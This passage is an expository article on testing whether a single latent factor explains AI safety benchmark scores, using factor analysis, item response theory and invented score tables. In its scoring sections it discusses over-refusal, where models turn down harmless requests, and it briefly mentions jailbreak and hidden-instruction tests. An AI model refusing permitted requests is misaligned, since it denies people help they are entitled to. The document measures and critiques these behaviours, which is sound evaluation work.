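# Testing whether a single latent factor explains many AI safety metrics

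## What the claim says, and what else could produce the same correlations

AI developers and outside researchers use many tests to judge the safety of language models. These tests measure, for example, how often a model refuses to help with a crime, how often it lies under pressure, and whether it accepts correction from the people who run it. Factor analysis is a family of statistical methods that look for a few unobserved variables that could explain many such scores. Psychologists developed it in the early twentieth century to study human intelligence. In the 2020s, researchers began applying it to language models, first to tests of ability and later to tests of safety. For example, *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) reported a general alignment factor across 24 models, where alignment is roughly the degree to which a model behaves as people intend.

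If a single latent factor governs all of a model's safety behaviour, an evaluator can run a few tests and infer the rest, and a developer who improves one behaviour may improve the others too. Petrova and Burden raise both possibilities. If the factor is only a convenient average, the inferences can be wrong and the improvements may not spread, most likely in whichever behaviour nobody tested.

Here are invented scores for six models on four safety tests. Each test runs from 0 to 100, and higher is safer. (A jailbreak is a prompt that someone has crafted to get round a model's safeguards.)

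| Model | Honesty under pressure | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks resisted | Corrections accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 89 | 75 | 77 |
| B | 82 | 95 | 55 | 85 |
| C | 74 | 83 | 45 | 73 |
| D | 66 | 71 | 65 | 81 |
| E | 58 | 77 | 25 | 69 |
| F | 50 | 65 | 35 | 65 |

To correlate two columns, we standardise each one by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which turns every score into a distance above or below average. We then multiply each model's two standardised scores and average the products over the models to get r. It lies between −1 and 1, and it is positive when models that beat the average on one test tend to beat it on the other. Honesty and refusal correlate at 0.89 here, refusal and jailbreak resistance at only 0.43, and the other four pairs at between 0.66 and 0.77.

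All six correlations are positive, a pattern psychologists call a positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) reports one in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of ability. Such a pattern means that models that score well on one test tend to score well on the others, but it doesn't show what goes on inside any one model.

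### The one-factor model

The hypothesis of a single common factor has an exact form. Call each column of scores an indicator. For standardised indicators, the one-factor model is

xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

where xᵢ is a language model's score on indicator i. The Greek letter η (eta) stands for the latent factor, a variable that nobody observes directly; each language model has one value of it, and by convention it has mean 0 and variance 1 across models. The loading λᵢ (lambda) is a fixed number for each indicator and measures how strongly that indicator depends on the factor. The last term, εᵢ (epsilon), is everything else that affects the score: measurement noise, plus whatever is peculiar to that one test. The model assumes that each ε is uncorrelated with η and with every other ε.

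These assumptions determine what the correlations must look like. For standardised scores the correlation is just the covariance, and multiplying out gives

rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ var(η) + λᵢ cov(η, εⱼ) + λⱼ cov(η, εᵢ) + cov(εᵢ, εⱼ)

The variance of η is 1 and the last three terms are zero, which leaves

rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

The correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, so four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 should have pairwise correlations of 0.72, 0.63, 0.54, 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Among models with the same value of η, the tests should be uncorrelated.

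The product rule is a real restriction, because four loadings have to reproduce six correlations. (With three indicators there are three loadings and three correlations, so there is usually nothing left to test.) It also gives a quick check on a table of scores. If the rule holds, r₁₂r₁₃/r₂₃ equals λ₁², and every pair of partner tests should give the same λ₁. In the invented table, the honesty loading is 0.88 when the partners are jailbreaks and corrections, 0.98 with refusals and corrections, and 1.26 with refusals and jailbreaks. The last value is impossible, since with one factor the loading is itself a correlation and cannot exceed 1. Six models are far too few to tell a broken rule from chance, but the example shows that positive correlations are not enough for one factor. They are not necessary either, because an indicator with a negative loading also fits the equation.

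### Three claims that sound alike

People who report a general factor may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

The weakest is a summary claim, which says that one number describes the scores well. The standard tool is the first principal component, the weighted sum of indicators that captures as much of their total variance as possible. In the invented table it captures 77%. With d indicators whose average correlation is r̄, the first component must capture at least (1 + (d − 1)r̄)/d of the variance. Here r̄ is 0.70 and d is 4, so that minimum is also 77%. A large first component therefore shows little more than that the correlations are positive and sizeable, whatever made them so. The summary claim needs no further support, except perhaps a check that the summary predicts scores left out of it.

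The one-factor model is the stronger claim that the indicators correlate only because they all depend on the same factor. To support it, researchers have to show that the products of the loadings, λᵢλⱼ, match the observed correlations to within sampling error, and that models with two or three factors do not fit clearly better. The honesty loading of 1.26 suggests that a high share of variance is not enough, since it occurs even though one component explains 77% of the variance.

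The strongest is the structural claim, that the factor is a real cause and that outside influences reach the indicators only through it. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020), in *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor*, point out that a well-fitting one-factor model does not imply this. The same equation can fit when a treatment acts on each indicator separately and never touches a common variable. But the structural claim does have a consequence that one can test, even though nobody observes η. Suppose some change to training shifts the average of indicator i by Δᵢ. If the change acts only through the factor, then

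Δᵢ/λᵢ = Δⱼ/λⱼ

for every pair of indicators. Take two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.6. A change that raises the first by 0.45 standard deviations must raise the second by 0.30. If the second does not move, the structural claim is false, however well the correlations fit. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied the same reasoning to a standard questionnaire on satisfaction with life and its relation to later deaths, and found strong evidence against a single causal "life satisfaction" behind the items. A rejection of this kind does not identify the right causal graph, only a wrong one.

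*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports a factor analysis of responses to MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages. The first eigenvalue (the variance along the leading dimension) was 7.37 times the next, and the paper concludes that models refuse different harms mainly through "a shared mechanism". The ratio supports a dominant dimension across models, but it cannot by itself support a claim about a mechanism inside them. The paper also cites interpretability research, the study of models' internal workings, which found that a single direction in a model's internal activity mediates refusal. That finding is much closer to the evidence needed for a claim about mechanism, though it concerns refusal and not safety in general.

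These claims depend on whether the measurement is reflective or formative. In reflective measurement, the latent variable causes the indicators, as a fever raises the reading on every thermometer, whereas in formative measurement the construct is produced by or made up of its indicators. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) divides formative indicators into two kinds. Causal indicators help to bring about a latent variable without fully determining it. The paper's example is education, income and occupational prestige as causes of socioeconomic status. Composite indicators are the parts of a weighted sum that has no existence beyond them.

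A principal component is a weighted sum of this sort. Borsboom (2006) argued, in the context of personality research, that component analysis treats the construct as a product of the observations, so it cannot justify the claim that the construct caused them. This also applies to any alignment factor that rests on principal components alone.

Bollen and Bauldry say that no definitive statistical test separates causes of a latent variable from effects of it, and they suggest some thought experiments instead. One is to ask whether every indicator should change when the latent variable changes. If a model became more inclined to do what its developers intend, one might well expect it to become more honest and more accepting of correction. If an engineer blocked one family of jailbreaks with a filter, the average safety score would go up, but it would be odd to say that the model's general alignment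 had risen and raised the jailbreak score. Another check is to drop an indicator. Reflective indicators of similar quality are more or less interchangeable, whereas removing income from socioeconomic status changes what the phrase means.

### Spearman's pupils and Thomson's dice

People have argued over what positive correlations prove since factor analysis began. In 1904, the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported in *General Intelligence* the correlations among six measures of pupils at a preparatory school: classics, French, English, mathematics, the ability to tell musical pitches apart, and musical talent. The key results came from 22 boys. Every correlation was positive, ranging from 0.83 between classics and French to 0.40 between pitch and musical talent.

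Spearman was struck by how orderly the correlations were. With the measures ranked from classics to music, the correlations almost always shrank from left to right and from top to bottom of the table. The product rule explains this pattern, because under one factor any two columns should stand in a constant ratio. Dividing the classics column by the French one gives 1.16 for English, 1.04 for mathematics, 1.02 for pitch and 1.11 for music, which is fairly close to constant. Spearman attributed the correlations to a "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in brackets allow for more than one function, which later debate tended to forget.

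Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, used dice to show that scores can meet Spearman's criterion for a general factor without having one. He treated the total of a set of dice as the score on a test, and made two tests correlate by having them share some dice. A test with 20 dice and a test with 21 that have 5 in common should correlate at 5/√(20 × 21), or 0.24. He then built ten tests from 145 dice, of which 109 belonged to one test each and 36 to several. No die counted towards more than five tests, so there was no general factor. Thomson and his students threw all the dice 36 times, once for each member of an imaginary class, and applied Spearman's criterion to the scores. With a general factor, the corrected correlation between columns of the correlation table should be 1. The average for the dice was 1.04 (the correction for sampling error can overshoot).

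Thomson also compared the theoretical correlations for his dice with those for a similar arrangement that did have a general factor. They differed by 0.016 on average, and he estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects to tell the two arrangements apart. Spearman objected that the dice arrangement was contrived. Thomson agreed that it was not random, but replied that it still met the criterion. He thought general ability might well exist, but that the calculations could not distinguish it from overlapping group factors.

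Thomson later developed this into a theory in which each test draws at random on a large pool of small mental "bonds". *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) objects that this is Spearman's theory in another form. If test i draws on a fraction pᵢ of the pool, the expected correlation between two tests is √pᵢ × √pⱼ. This is the one-factor product rule with √pᵢ as the loading, and the pool is then just general ability divided into small parts. *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) accepts that the two theories are statistically indistinguishable but holds that they give radically different accounts of how the brain works.

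Tredoux is right about the algebra, but the difference between one factor and many overlapping habits still matters to someone who wants to change a language model. Further training could alter the habits that one test uses and leave the rest alone if honesty and refusal draw on overlapping collections of thousands of learned habits, but not if both depend on a single factor.

### The rival explanations

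Overlapping causes are one of several alternatives. Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) complained that many researchers automatically assume the reflective arrangement, and listed others that are equally legitimate. In the one-factor graph, an arrow runs from a single node labelled "alignment" to each score, and no arrows connect the scores to each other. For AI safety scores, six more alternatives are worth considering, each of which changes the structure of that graph or the label on its node.

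**Several correlated factors** could produce the same correlations. Each factor affects its own group of scores, and the factors correlate with each other. For example, one might govern refusal and another truthfulness. If the factors correlate strongly enough, all the scores correlate positively and the first principal component is large. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) favoured three factors over one in the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks. Two of the factors correlated at 0.65, high enough that they could easily look like one factor in a small set of tests. Another pair correlated at 0.01.

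**General capability.** A more capable model may be better at spotting a disguised harmful request or understanding what a test requires. The graph would then have the same shape as the one-factor graph, but with capability as the top node, so the safety scores alone can't show which explanation is right. This alternative is serious because capability scores are themselves strongly correlated. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor accounted for 75% of the variance in ten ability benchmarks across 156 models. Model size may in turn belong above capability in the graph, since Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for size.

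**A shared judge or format.** Researchers often have a language model grade the answers. If that judge favours long, courteous replies, models that write them will look safer on every metric it grades. A shared answer format, such as multiple choice, can also make scores correlate. Statisticians call this a method effect. Unlike the other rival explanations, it can produce correlated scores even when the behaviours themselves are unrelated.

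**Developers who train for many goals at once.** A company that spends heavily on safety will probably train its models to be honest, to refuse dangerous requests and to resist jailbreaks, with separate data for each. The company's effort affects each kind of training, and each kind of training affects its own score. Petrova and Burden concede that their pattern could have arisen this way. The one-factor equation may fit such data well, with η standing for the safety budget, which is a real common cause. The structural claim still fails, because someone who trains model F for honesty alone changes its honesty score without changing the budget, and has no reason to expect the other scores to change.

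The correlations could also arise without a common factor if the behaviours influence one another directly. For example, admitting mistakes may make a model more likely to accept correction, and vice versa. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues showed in simulations that abilities which help one another develop become positively correlated even without a general factor. However, *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) failed to confirm this idea in data from 5,200 people.

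If training one behaviour improves others, that alone does not establish a general factor, because mutual influence also predicts this result. In the one-factor graph, no arrows run from one indicator to another, so the others improve only if the training changes the factor itself. Improvement in proportion to the loadings, across several different kinds of training, would be much harder to explain without a general factor.

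**The factor may be a composite that its parts define.** In this case the scores determine the total, as when an organisation averages its test scores and calls the result a safety index. The index may be useful, but it does not explain why the scores correlate, so another account on this list must explain that. There is also no reason to expect that intervening on the index would change the scores.

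Several of these explanations can be true at once. The correlation among a set of safety scores might come partly from capability, partly from a shared judge and partly from a real alignment factor, so a test of the one-factor account has to check each rival explanation separately.

| Rival | What it predicts that the one-factor account does not | Check that separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Many small overlapping causes | A change to one small cause moves only the tests that draw on it | Make narrow changes to a model and see which scores move; correlations alone may never settle it |
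| Several correlated factors | Some groups of tests correlate more strongly than the product of their loadings allows | Compare the fit of models with one, two and three factors |
| General capability | Safety scores stop correlating among models of equal ability | Measure capability on separate tests and hold it fixed |
| Shared judge or format | Correlations fall when the scores come from different judges or formats | Regrade the same answers with another judge; test the same behaviour in another format |
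| Developers who train for many goals | Correlations weaken among models with similar safety training, and training for one goal moves one score | Compare models within a model family; train one model for a single goal |
| Behaviours that influence one another | A change in one behaviour spreads to its neighbours, in amounts that do not follow the loadings | Change one behaviour at a time and compare each effect with its loading |
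| A composite | The parts need not correlate, and dropping one changes what the total means | Ask whether a change in the construct should change every score; drop or replace tests and see whether the construct survives |

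## Preparing the models and the scores

Every check in that table starts from a matrix of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test. Whoever builds the matrix has to choose the models and tests, decide what a high score means, and handle missing scores. Some of these choices can create or hide a factor.

### Which models enter

The correlation between two tests depends on how much the models differ. Suppose each test has a loading of 0.8 on η, so that the tests correlate at 0.64. Now suppose we keep only models with similar values of η, which halves its standard deviation and cuts its variance to a quarter. The covariance between the tests drops to 0.64 × 0.25 = 0.16. Each test's variance drops from 1 to 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, because the variance specific to that test (0.36) stays the same. The correlation is now 0.16/0.52, or 0.31, although the tests haven't changed.

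Psychologists call this range restriction. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* distinguishes a direct form, where researchers select their sample on the variable they are studying, from an indirect form, where they select it on a related variable. A study that includes only frontier models (the most capable of their day) restricts the range indirectly if safety scores correlate with capability.

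Selecting models on a combination of scores can distort correlations more. Suppose two scores are independent and normally distributed, and a company releases only models whose total is above average. A released model that is weak on one score must be strong on the other, so the two scores correlate at −0.47 among released models. *A 'compensatory selection' effect with standardized tests* describes this effect in academic testing and notes that it can distort a correlation even when the selected people cover the full range of scores. Outside researchers can't easily correct for it because they never see the models that a company held back.

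The choice of models can reverse the sign of a correlation in real data. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) reports an example from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH (mathematics problems) and MuSR (a reasoning test) had a rank correlation of about +0.50. Among the 188 models with public scores for every subtask, a group that over-represents well-known models, the correlation was −0.64. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mix of model sizes. But holding size fixed within the 188 models barely changed the correlation, so something else about how those models were chosen or trained probably matters too.

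Small panels of models also add noise. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, compared two tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. In R-Judge, a model reads records of an agent's actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. AgentHarm measures how much of each harmful task a model completes. Across seven models, the share of harmless records that a model labelled safe on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with its safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. In a quarter of random seven-model subsets of the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction.

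Any choice of models affects the result. A wide range makes a factor easier to detect, but differences in capability can then raise every correlation. I would therefore be wary of relying on a single correlation matrix. It is more sensible to run the analysis on the wide set, repeat it on the frontier models, and state which group the claim is about.

### Near-duplicate tests and mixed ones

Including several versions of the same test can inflate the apparent general factor. Suppose three of five safety tests are versions of the same jailbreak test and correlate with each other at 0.9, while the other two correlate with nothing. The first principal component has an eigenvalue of 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8, which is 56% of the total variance of 5. Adding two more versions of the jailbreak test raises the share to 4.6/7, or 66%, without measuring anything new. Such tests violate the one-factor model's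 assumption that the ε terms are uncorrelated, because they share prompts or wording as well as η.

Real suites contain pairs of highly correlated benchmarks. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two collections of harmful requests, correlated at 0.89 in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, two of the six benchmarks (BBH and MMLU-Pro) correlated at 0.96. Sha and Zhao measure such redundancy with the participation ratio, (Σℓ)²/Σℓ², where the ℓ are the eigenvalues. It equals 1 when one component accounts for all the variance and K when K components share it equally. The ratio was 1.7 for the six benchmarks, and dropping MMLU-Pro changed it by less than 0.02. The ratio also depends on which models are included. It was 1.60 for a group of fairly strong models and 2.68 for the strongest.

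The analyst should identify duplicate tests by their content, such as shared prompts or a common source, before looking at the correlations. Correlation alone doesn't justify dropping a test, since a real general factor would also make tests correlate. Labels are a poor guide to duplication. Sha and Zhao found that the 20 categories of one benchmark for calling software functions collapsed into seven groups. Averaging duplicates into one column keeps their information without counting it several times.

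The opposite error is to average unlike tests into one column. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) examined a safety score averaged from nine tests, seven of whether models refuse harmful prompts and two of whether their output contains harmful language. It compared the resulting ranking of models with one from freshly written harmful prompts, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The τ was −0.016 for the nine-test average and 0.670 for the seven refusal tests alone. A factor analysis that used the nine-test average as an indicator would have found almost no relation between "safety" and refusal.

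### Which way each score points

Over-refusal means turning down a harmless request because it looks harmful, such as a shopkeeper asking how shoplifters avoid getting caught. Benchmarks usually give higher scores for the desired behaviour, which is refusing harmful requests on a refusal test and answering harmless ones on an over-refusal test. A model that refuses everything therefore gets full marks on the refusal test and zero on the over-refusal test. If models differ mainly in how readily they refuse, the two scores will be negatively correlated even though higher is better on both.

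Scoring direction can change the average correlation between tests, as results from *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* show. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, but OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal test, correlated negatively with both (the two values were −0.67 and −0.77). The mean of the three correlations is (0.89 − 0.67 − 0.77)/3, or −0.18. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard, so that a high score means more refusals, makes all three correlations positive and raises the mean to 0.78.

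The study then chose 25 questions for each model adaptively and checked how well they recovered the models' ranking on the full composite. The rank correlation on models held out of the fitting was 0.79 before the reversal and 0.96 after it. When the composite covered all eight benchmarks in the study, the reversal raised recovery with 25 random questions from 0.65 to 0.82.

The reversed composite is more coherent, but it measures strictness, so it isn't a better measure of safety. A model that refuses every request would get the highest score.

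In a factor analysis, reversing a column changes the sign of its loading but not the eigenvalues or the fit. The sign matters for interpretation because a general alignment factor should have positive loadings on every score where higher means better behaviour. An analyst who reverses columns until all the loadings are positive is no longer testing that hypothesis. Analysts should instead choose each score's direction based on what the test is for, and report any negative loading as a finding.

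The size of the trade-off varies between studies. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) reports a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusal of toxic prompts and refusal of harmless ones across 32 models, and Deniz and colleagues also report a strong link. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports a correlation of only −0.03 between over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and concludes that the two failures are largely independent. I'm not sure the data support that conclusion, because several of the models almost never complied with a harmful prompt, and it is hard to detect a relationship when one of the scores hardly varies.

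### Scores that reward a constant answer

A column can also have the right label and direction and still fail to measure judgement. R-Judge's headline metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Let π be the proportion of records that really are unsafe. A model that answers "unsafe" every time has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so

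F1 = 2 × π × 1/(π + 1) = 2π/(1 + π)

In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the constant answer scores 1.054/1.527 = 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that this beats five of the 21 models they scored, all of which distinguished safe from unsafe records to some degree. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records, gives the constant answer 0.5, the same as guessing.

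The choice of metric also changes how strongly R-Judge scores correlate with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When the same answers from 20 models were scored in three ways, the rank correlation with MMLU was 0.76 for F1, 0.71 for balanced accuracy, and 0.16 for specificity, the share of safe records that a model recognises as safe. R-Judge would therefore look like a capability test if scored by F1 or balanced accuracy, but not if scored by specificity.

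An easy precaution is to work out what score each metric would give a model that always refuses, one that always complies, and one that can't do the task. On AgentHarm, the third model gets credit for safety when it attempts a harmful task and fails.

### Ceilings, floors and missing cells

When almost all models score near the maximum on a test, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and correlations with other tests shrink much as they do under range restriction. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) found in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95 on Anthropic Red Team, a set of adversarial prompts. Such a test could easily get a low loading in a factor analysis, which could be mistaken for evidence that it measures something separate.

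Harder or more varied prompts help keep models from scoring at the ceiling. With a single jailbreak prompt, 11 of the 22 models that Wang and colleagues tested refused every request. Averaging over three jailbreak prompts left no model at the ceiling. After adjustment for knowledge scores, the correlation between jailbreak scores and AgentHarm was 0.50 with the single prompt and 0.72 with the three.

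Floors have the same effect at the low end of the scale. If no model passes a question, its scores have no variance and can't be correlated with anything, so the analyst has to drop it.

Some models also lack scores on some benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, started with 548 model configurations from a public leaderboard, where a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting. Before looking at any scores, Zhu decided to keep benchmarks with scores for at least 60 models, and configurations with scores on at least eight of the 13 benchmarks that passed. That left 421 configurations, but only 96 had results on all twelve benchmarks in the main analysis. Zhu used only those 96 rather than filling in missing scores, and limited the conclusions to them. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 169 of 192 models had responses on all eight benchmarks, but 35 of those were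 left out of the factor analysis because a judge had failed to return a valid score on at least one question.

Dropping models with missing scores is harmless only if the gaps are unrelated to the scores, and often they are related. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) notes that laboratories and leaderboards evaluate frontier models on more benchmarks than older ones, so keeping only complete rows over-represents frontier models. Filling each gap with the column's average instead weakens correlations, and computing each correlation from whichever models have both scores can produce a correlation matrix that no complete set of scores could have.

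Invalid outputs leave gaps that are particularly hard to handle. On InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads, Wang and colleagues got valid output for between 39% and 100% of items, depending on the model, and more capable models tended to produce more of it. Llama-3.1-8B gave a valid answer on only 116 of 300 items and resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its score would fall to 12% if every invalid output counted as a successful attack, and rise to 74% if they all counted as safe. A researcher can run the whole analysis under both extremes and check whether the factor still appears.

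### Single answers or benchmark averages

So far each column has been an average over many questions. An average gives every question equal weight, including those that all models pass. Item response theory (IRT) works with the individual answers instead. In its two-parameter form, the probability that model m gives the safe answer to question j is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−aⱼ(θₘ − bⱼ)))

Here θₘ (theta) is the model's latent ability, in this case its tendency to answer the way the benchmark rewards. The difficulty bⱼ is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination aⱼ measures how sharply the probability of passing rises around that point.

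For a question with difficulty b = 0.5 and discrimination a = 2, a model with ability θ = 1 has a(θ − b) = 2 × 0.5 = 1, so it passes with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 0.73. A model with ability 0 passes with probability 0.27. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the probabilities would be 0.56 and 0.44, and the question would barely separate the models. Discrimination corresponds to a factor loading, and the equation is a one-factor model for yes-or-no answers.

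IRT puts models that answered different questions on the same ability scale, which helps with missing data. It can also separate models that score near the ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, Spagliardi and colleagues found abilities from 1.19 to 6.06 among the 67 models with scores above 0.95. I'd treat that spread with some caution, because the gap of nearly five units depends on few failures. The test has 1,000 prompts, so a model that scores 0.957 has failed 43 of them and one that scores 0.999 has failed one.

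Discrimination, a, is hard to estimate from few models. Suppose the nine safest of 30 models pass a question and the other 21 fail it. A steeper curve always fits such a clean split better, so the best estimate of a is infinite, and the software returns whatever large number it had reached when it stopped. With few models, clean splits often happen by luck. The usual remedy is a prior, a distribution chosen in advance that gives more weight to plausible values and so pulls extreme estimates back. Spagliardi and colleagues, who had between 29 and 82 models per benchmark, used a prior for discrimination with a median of 1 and 95% of its weight between about 0.14 and 7.1. That prior also rules out negative discrimination, so researchers can't use a negative estimate to detect a question that was scored backwards.

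*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tested how much priors help. The researchers split their models at random into two halves, fitted each half separately, and picked the 25 questions with the highest discrimination in the first half. They then measured how much of that discrimination remained in the second. Without priors, 28% remained on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. With priors, 68% and 76% remained. Even with priors, then, the selected AdvBench questions lost about a third of their discrimination in a new set of models. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters depend on the models used to estimate them and aren't fixed properties of the questions.

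To derive the three factors mentioned earlier, the same study fitted the two-parameter model to each of the eight benchmarks separately, then factor-analysed the resulting ability estimates. Errors in these estimates push the correlations between them towards zero, but the effect should be small because each benchmark has at least 200 questions. As a check, the researchers also fitted all the questions at once, which meant estimating up to about 25,000 parameters from 134 models' answers.

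The number of factors found can depend on whether the analysis uses category averages or single questions. For the function-calling benchmark with 20 categories, Sha and Zhao found that the second component explained 26% of the variance in category averages but 5% in single questions. Ordinary correlations between yes-or-no answers are also too low, which makes a benchmark appear to have more dimensions than it does. Factor counts from averages and from single answers are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same models and the same test.

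## Deciding how many factors the scores need

Once the table of scores is clean, the analyst can test whether one factor is enough to explain the correlations. Several popular tools indicate one factor even when two factors produced the scores. Two invented matrices, for which the correct number of factors is known, show how this happens.

Each matrix describes four tests with loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. In matrix A, all four depend on a single factor. In matrix B, tests 1 and 2 depend on one factor (say, honesty) and tests 3 and 4 on another (say, refusal), and the two factors correlate at 0.6. The correlation between an honesty test and a refusal test in B is therefore the product of their loadings times 0.6. For tests 1 and 3, this is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.378.

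| | Matrix A (one factor) | Matrix B (two factors) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests 1 and 2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Tests 3 and 4 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Tests 1 and 3 | 0.63 | 0.378 |
| Tests 1 and 4 | 0.54 | 0.324 |
| Tests 2 and 3 | 0.56 | 0.336 |
| Tests 2 and 4 | 0.48 | 0.288 |
| Eigenvalues | 2.69, 0.60, 0.45, 0.27 | 2.25, 0.89, 0.58, 0.28 |
| Share of the first component | 67% | 56% |

### Components are not factors

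Every correlation in B is positive, and the first principal component takes 56% of the variance, barely more than the 55.8% that the average correlation of 0.41 guarantees. An old rule of thumb keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that it captures more variance than a single standardised test does. By that rule B has one dimension, just like A. (Products of correlations do separate the two matrices: r₁₂r₃₄ equals r₁₃r₂₄ in A but is almost three times as large in B.)

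Principal component analysis (PCA) summarizes all the variance in the scores, including noise and variance specific to one test, while factor analysis models only the variance that tests share. Factor analysis replaces the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with communalities, which are the shares of each test's variance that come from the factors. In a one-factor model, a test's communality is its squared loading.

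PCA and factor analysis give different results on A. PCA gives the four tests loadings of 0.89, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.73 on the first component. If these were factor loadings, tests 3 and 4 would correlate at 0.80 × 0.73 = 0.58, but they correlate at 0.42. Factor analysis recovers the true loadings, which reproduce all six correlations exactly. The factor accounts for 57.5% of the total variance, whereas PCA's first component accounts for 67%. This gap narrows as the number of tests and their reliability increase, so it matters mainly for small safety suites.

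Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) add in *AI Cartography* that confirmatory factor analysis, unlike PCA, tests whether the proposed factors explain all the correlation among the scores.

### Cronbach's alpha

Researchers often support an overall score by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently a set of tests ranks the same models. For d standardised tests with average correlation r̄,

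α = d r̄ / (1 + (d − 1) r̄)

Alpha depends only on the number of tests and their average correlation, so we can't use it to tell how the correlations are arranged. Alpha is 0.83 for A and 0.74 for B, and many researchers would accept either value.

In a more extreme case, ten tests form two groups of five. Tests in the same group correlate at 0.8, and tests in different groups don't correlate at all. Of the 45 pairs, 20 are within a group, so the average correlation r̄ is 0.36 and alpha is 0.85. This alpha is higher than A's, even though the tests measure two unrelated things. A high alpha means that the total score is fairly repeatable, but it isn't evidence that a single factor explains the scores.

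### Parallel analysis

Even pure noise has a largest eigenvalue above 1, because some columns of random numbers will correlate by chance. With d tests and n models, noise eigenvalues reach up to about (1 + √(d/n))². That is 2.9 for 12 tests and 24 models, or nearly a quarter of the total variance, and 1.5 for the same tests and 240 models. Parallel analysis, which John Horn proposed in 1965, replaces the fixed cut-off of 1 with one that fits the size of the table. BPS's *Finding the magic number*, a guide from the British Psychological Society, ranks it above the other common methods. It works as follows:

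1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real correlation matrix and sort them from largest to smallest.
2. Fill a table of the same size with unrelated random numbers and compute its eigenvalues. Shuffling each real column separately also works, and it preserves ceilings and skewed scores.
3. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and record the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalue, the second largest, and so on.
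4. Compare the real eigenvalues with these thresholds in order, and stop at the first one that fails to exceed its threshold. The number that passed is the number of factors.

Parallel analysis works well for the first factor and less well for later ones. Eigenvalues always add up to the number of tests, so a large first eigenvalue leaves less for the rest. Random data have no large first factor, so their second eigenvalue is too high a threshold for the second eigenvalue of the real data. In B the second eigenvalue is 0.89, while in random data for four tests it is typically a little above 1 and approaches 1 as the number of models grows. Parallel analysis would therefore give one factor for B even with a million models.

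Suppose two factors correlate at φ, each has m tests, and all the loadings are equal. The second factor becomes visible, with an eigenvalue above 1, only if φ is less than (m − 1)/m. This limit is 0.5 with two tests per factor, which is why B fails at 0.6. It rises to 0.67 with three tests and 0.83 with six. A suite with only two tests for each kind of behaviour is therefore biased towards finding a general factor.

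One remedy is to replace the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with communalities before running the comparison. With the correct communalities, the second eigenvalue is zero for A and 0.42 for B, and the random eigenvalues gather around zero, so with enough models the comparison would detect B's second factor. Another remedy is to test for a second factor by checking whether the real second eigenvalue is larger than the second eigenvalues of simulated scores that contain one factor.

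Published analyses show that the choice of method matters. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, parallel analysis kept three factors when based on communalities but two when based on PCA. Ilić and Gignac's analysis of 12 ability tests indicated one dimension, yet the one-factor model fitted poorly, with a Tucker–Lewis index of 0.814. Researchers usually want at least 0.95 on this measure of fit. Ilić and Gignac note that parallel analysis picks the wrong number of factors in roughly a quarter of cases.

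The method can also find far too many factors. The safety study applied a version of it to 5,055 individual questions answered by 134 models and got an upper bound of 22 components, an excess the study attributes to having so many more questions than models. Related models also cause problems because the method's random data has independent rows, while the rows of a real leaderboard are not independent.

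### Testing the fit of a stated model

Confirmatory factor analysis checks whether the factors explain the correlations, whereas parallel analysis only counts factors. The analyst specifies which tests load on which factors, the software finds the loadings that best reproduce the observed correlations, and a test statistic measures any remaining mismatch.

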